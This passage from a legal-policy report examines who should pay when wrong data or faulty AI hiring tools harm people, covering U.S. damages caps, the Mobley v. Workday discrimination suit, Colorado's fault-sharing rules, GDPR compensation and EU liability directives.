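The case for some limit is stronger than it appears from these figures. At the minimum of $100 each, damages for four million people come to $400 million, even if none of them lost money. After Congress banned shops from printing card expiry dates on receipts, it found that hundreds of lawsuits had followed and that none alleged harm to anyone's identity, according to notes in the U.S. Code. In 2008 it protected shops from claims of wilful breach over receipts they had already printed.

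Other consumer laws also have caps. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability* provision for electronic payments caps only a class's statutory damages, at $500,000 or 1 percent of the company's net worth, whichever is less. H.R. 5775 would also cap the losses that people can prove. *Ramirez* already keeps unharmed people from collecting damages in federal class actions, so a cap on actual losses would limit what harmed people can recover.

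Punitive damages also make up for errors that nobody discovers. If only one victim in ten finds out and sues successfully, a company that pays $10,000 per claim pays an average of $1,000 per error. It then has no financial reason to spend more than $1,000 preventing an error that does $10,000 of harm. Courts don't set punitive damages by this calculation, but abolishing them would widen the gap between the harm companies cause and what they pay for it.

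A related bill, H.R. 8141, would protect resellers that accurately pass on another agency's information. Under that bill, RentGrow could have reported the eviction lawsuit without its dismissal and owed the tenant nothing. The tenant could then have recovered money only if the original agency could be held responsible.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Vendors usually say their customers make the decisions. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, is testing that defence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was unsuccessful every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

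American laws against job discrimination cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional hiring tasks of turning some applicants away and moving others forward. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

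On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling about a company that did medical screening for employers. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. The state law can also protect applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state.

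All these rulings assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no court has found that Workday discriminated. The company told Claims Journal (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026) that its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026.

Workday opposed the request on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers, and that each customer decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. A hearing on the proposed classes is due on March 9, 2027.

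If one employer configures the software to reject everyone below a certain grade and another ignores the grades, the same software affects their applicants differently. That is a serious reason not to decide all the claims together, but it doesn't excuse Workday where its software did screen people out.

*Mobley* concerns discrimination, not inaccuracy. A parser that drops jobs from résumés at random would harm applicants without breaking these laws. Errors can be discriminatory, though, if they are more common in one group. Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats information such as employment gaps as a sign of illness or disability, and a dropped job can create a false gap.

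The agency theory still matters for wrong profiles because courts can use it to hold a vendor responsible for work that employers delegate to it, but it doesn't apply automatically. Discrimination laws mention agents, whereas the FCRA covers a vendor mainly if it is itself a consumer reporting agency, which is the question in *Kistler*.

### How Colorado divides the fault

Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's SB 26-189, and until 2030 the Colorado General Assembly requires the office to give companies 60 days to fix most violations that can be fixed. Dupree and Bates (2026), in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, note that this grace period doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. An employer that ignores a request for correction could comply on day 59, after someone else has taken the job.

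The Act also makes each company liable for its share of the fault in discrimination lawsuits under existing state law. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software as the vendor intended, so an employer that rejected nurses using a tool built for ranking sales staff would be solely liable. Companies can't use contracts to shift the cost of their own discrimination to somebody else.

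Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000, because the Act doesn't make either company liable for the other's share beyond what existing law provides. This is fair to the employer, but it leaves the loss with the applicant, the only party who did nothing wrong. The rule doesn't cover lawsuits over inaccurate data.

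### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the person must show actual damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. This harm requirement is lower than the one federal courts in the United States apply.

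In September 2025 the court ruled that feelings such as annoyance or worry can count as damage if the person proves them and their connection to the breach. The case involved a job applicant whose salary negotiations a German bank had mistakenly revealed to an outsider. Awards can be small: in a 2024 case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for merely losing control of the data. A person who can prove lost wages should recover much more, but has to show that the wrong data led to the refusal.

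Once the person has proved a breach and the damage it caused, a controller can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. A processor, which handles data on another company's instructions, is liable only if it broke its own duties or went against those instructions. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe themselves as processors, but that description is harder to defend if they use applicants' data to train their own models.

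Companies that decide together why and how to use data are joint controllers, and a person can exercise GDPR rights against any of them. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice limited this responsibility, ruling that a clothing retailer with a Facebook button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. An employer and a vendor that design a job screen together could well be joint controllers, while the broker that sold them an old address would probably be separately responsible.

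If several companies took part in the same processing and share responsibility, the person can claim the full amount from any one of them. Suppose a bank is 20 percent responsible for a customer's €10,000 loss and its vendor is 80 percent responsible. The customer can collect €10,000 from the bank, which can then reclaim €8,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the bank bears the loss, not the customer.

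### Two European directives on liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove such cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. In February 2025 it said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

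The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant has to prove a defect but not that anyone was careless. An applicant with a faulty match score may still not be able to use it, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. Its preamble specifies that purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves lead to liability under the directive.

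For example, someone injured by a car's faulty software can claim the wages they lose as a result, but an applicant who loses wages because of a faulty score can't, because they have no injury. A person who became clinically depressed after repeated rejections could try to claim, but would struggle to prove that the rejections caused it. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover a broker's false record.

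### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

One way to decide who should pay for a harm is to ask who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, a test the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent the harm. For wrong profiles, which party that is depends on the kind of error and on how many companies use the data.

Suppose a broker has 1,000 entries listing lawsuits as open. Checking them against the court register would cost $2 each, or $2,000 in total. A bank could instead ask the customer about the lawsuit before refusing, at $5 each time. If both checks catch every mistake, the broker's check is cheaper when the entries would lead to more than 400 refusals. For 100 refusals, the banks would spend only $500, but if the broker sells the data widely and the entries would lead to 1,000 refusals, the banks would spend $5,000.

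Brokers object that they can't know which entries will matter or how much somebody will lose. One person may lose a phone contract because of a record, while another may lose a house, and a broker that had to pay for both losses might delete useful records along with the bad ones. This is a fair objection to making brokers pay for every error, but it is less persuasive when a broker could have found the mistake in its own file, such as two birth years in one report.

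Vendors are best placed to catch faults in their software. When a résumé parser drops jobs from applicants' work histories, the vendor can fix it once, but thousands of employers would each have to notice it themselves. BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024. A fault in one of every 1,000 would affect more than 356,000 applications. Vendors reply that employers choose the thresholds and sometimes supply the wrong data themselves. That is a good reason to divide the cost, as Colorado does for discrimination, but it doesn't excuse vendors for faults that only they can see.

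The decision-maker has the best chance to stop an error just before it does harm. It knows what is at stake, it can speak to the person, and it is the only company in the chain that the person can easily find. It also chose to rely on the data. A small employer could reasonably object that it can't inspect a vendor's model or a broker's files, and would be paying for mistakes it couldn't have discovered.

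The best arrangement is probably to let the injured person claim the whole loss from the decision-maker when wrong data caused the refusal, and to let the decision-maker recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. This resembles the GDPR's rule for companies that share responsibility but would go further, because the decision-maker would pay first even if it had done nothing wrong. The person would not have to trace the error through companies they have never heard of, which an employer or bank with a contract and business records can do much more easily.

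The main risk is that large suppliers would use their contracts to cap what they repay. A small employer with little bargaining power could then have to pay most of the bill, and the vendor would have less reason to fix its software. Lawmakers would have to limit such clauses for the arrangement to work. Colorado's ban on shifting the cost of discrimination is a partial model, because it stops companies from passing on the cost of their own violations but doesn't guarantee that a blameless employer gets its money back.
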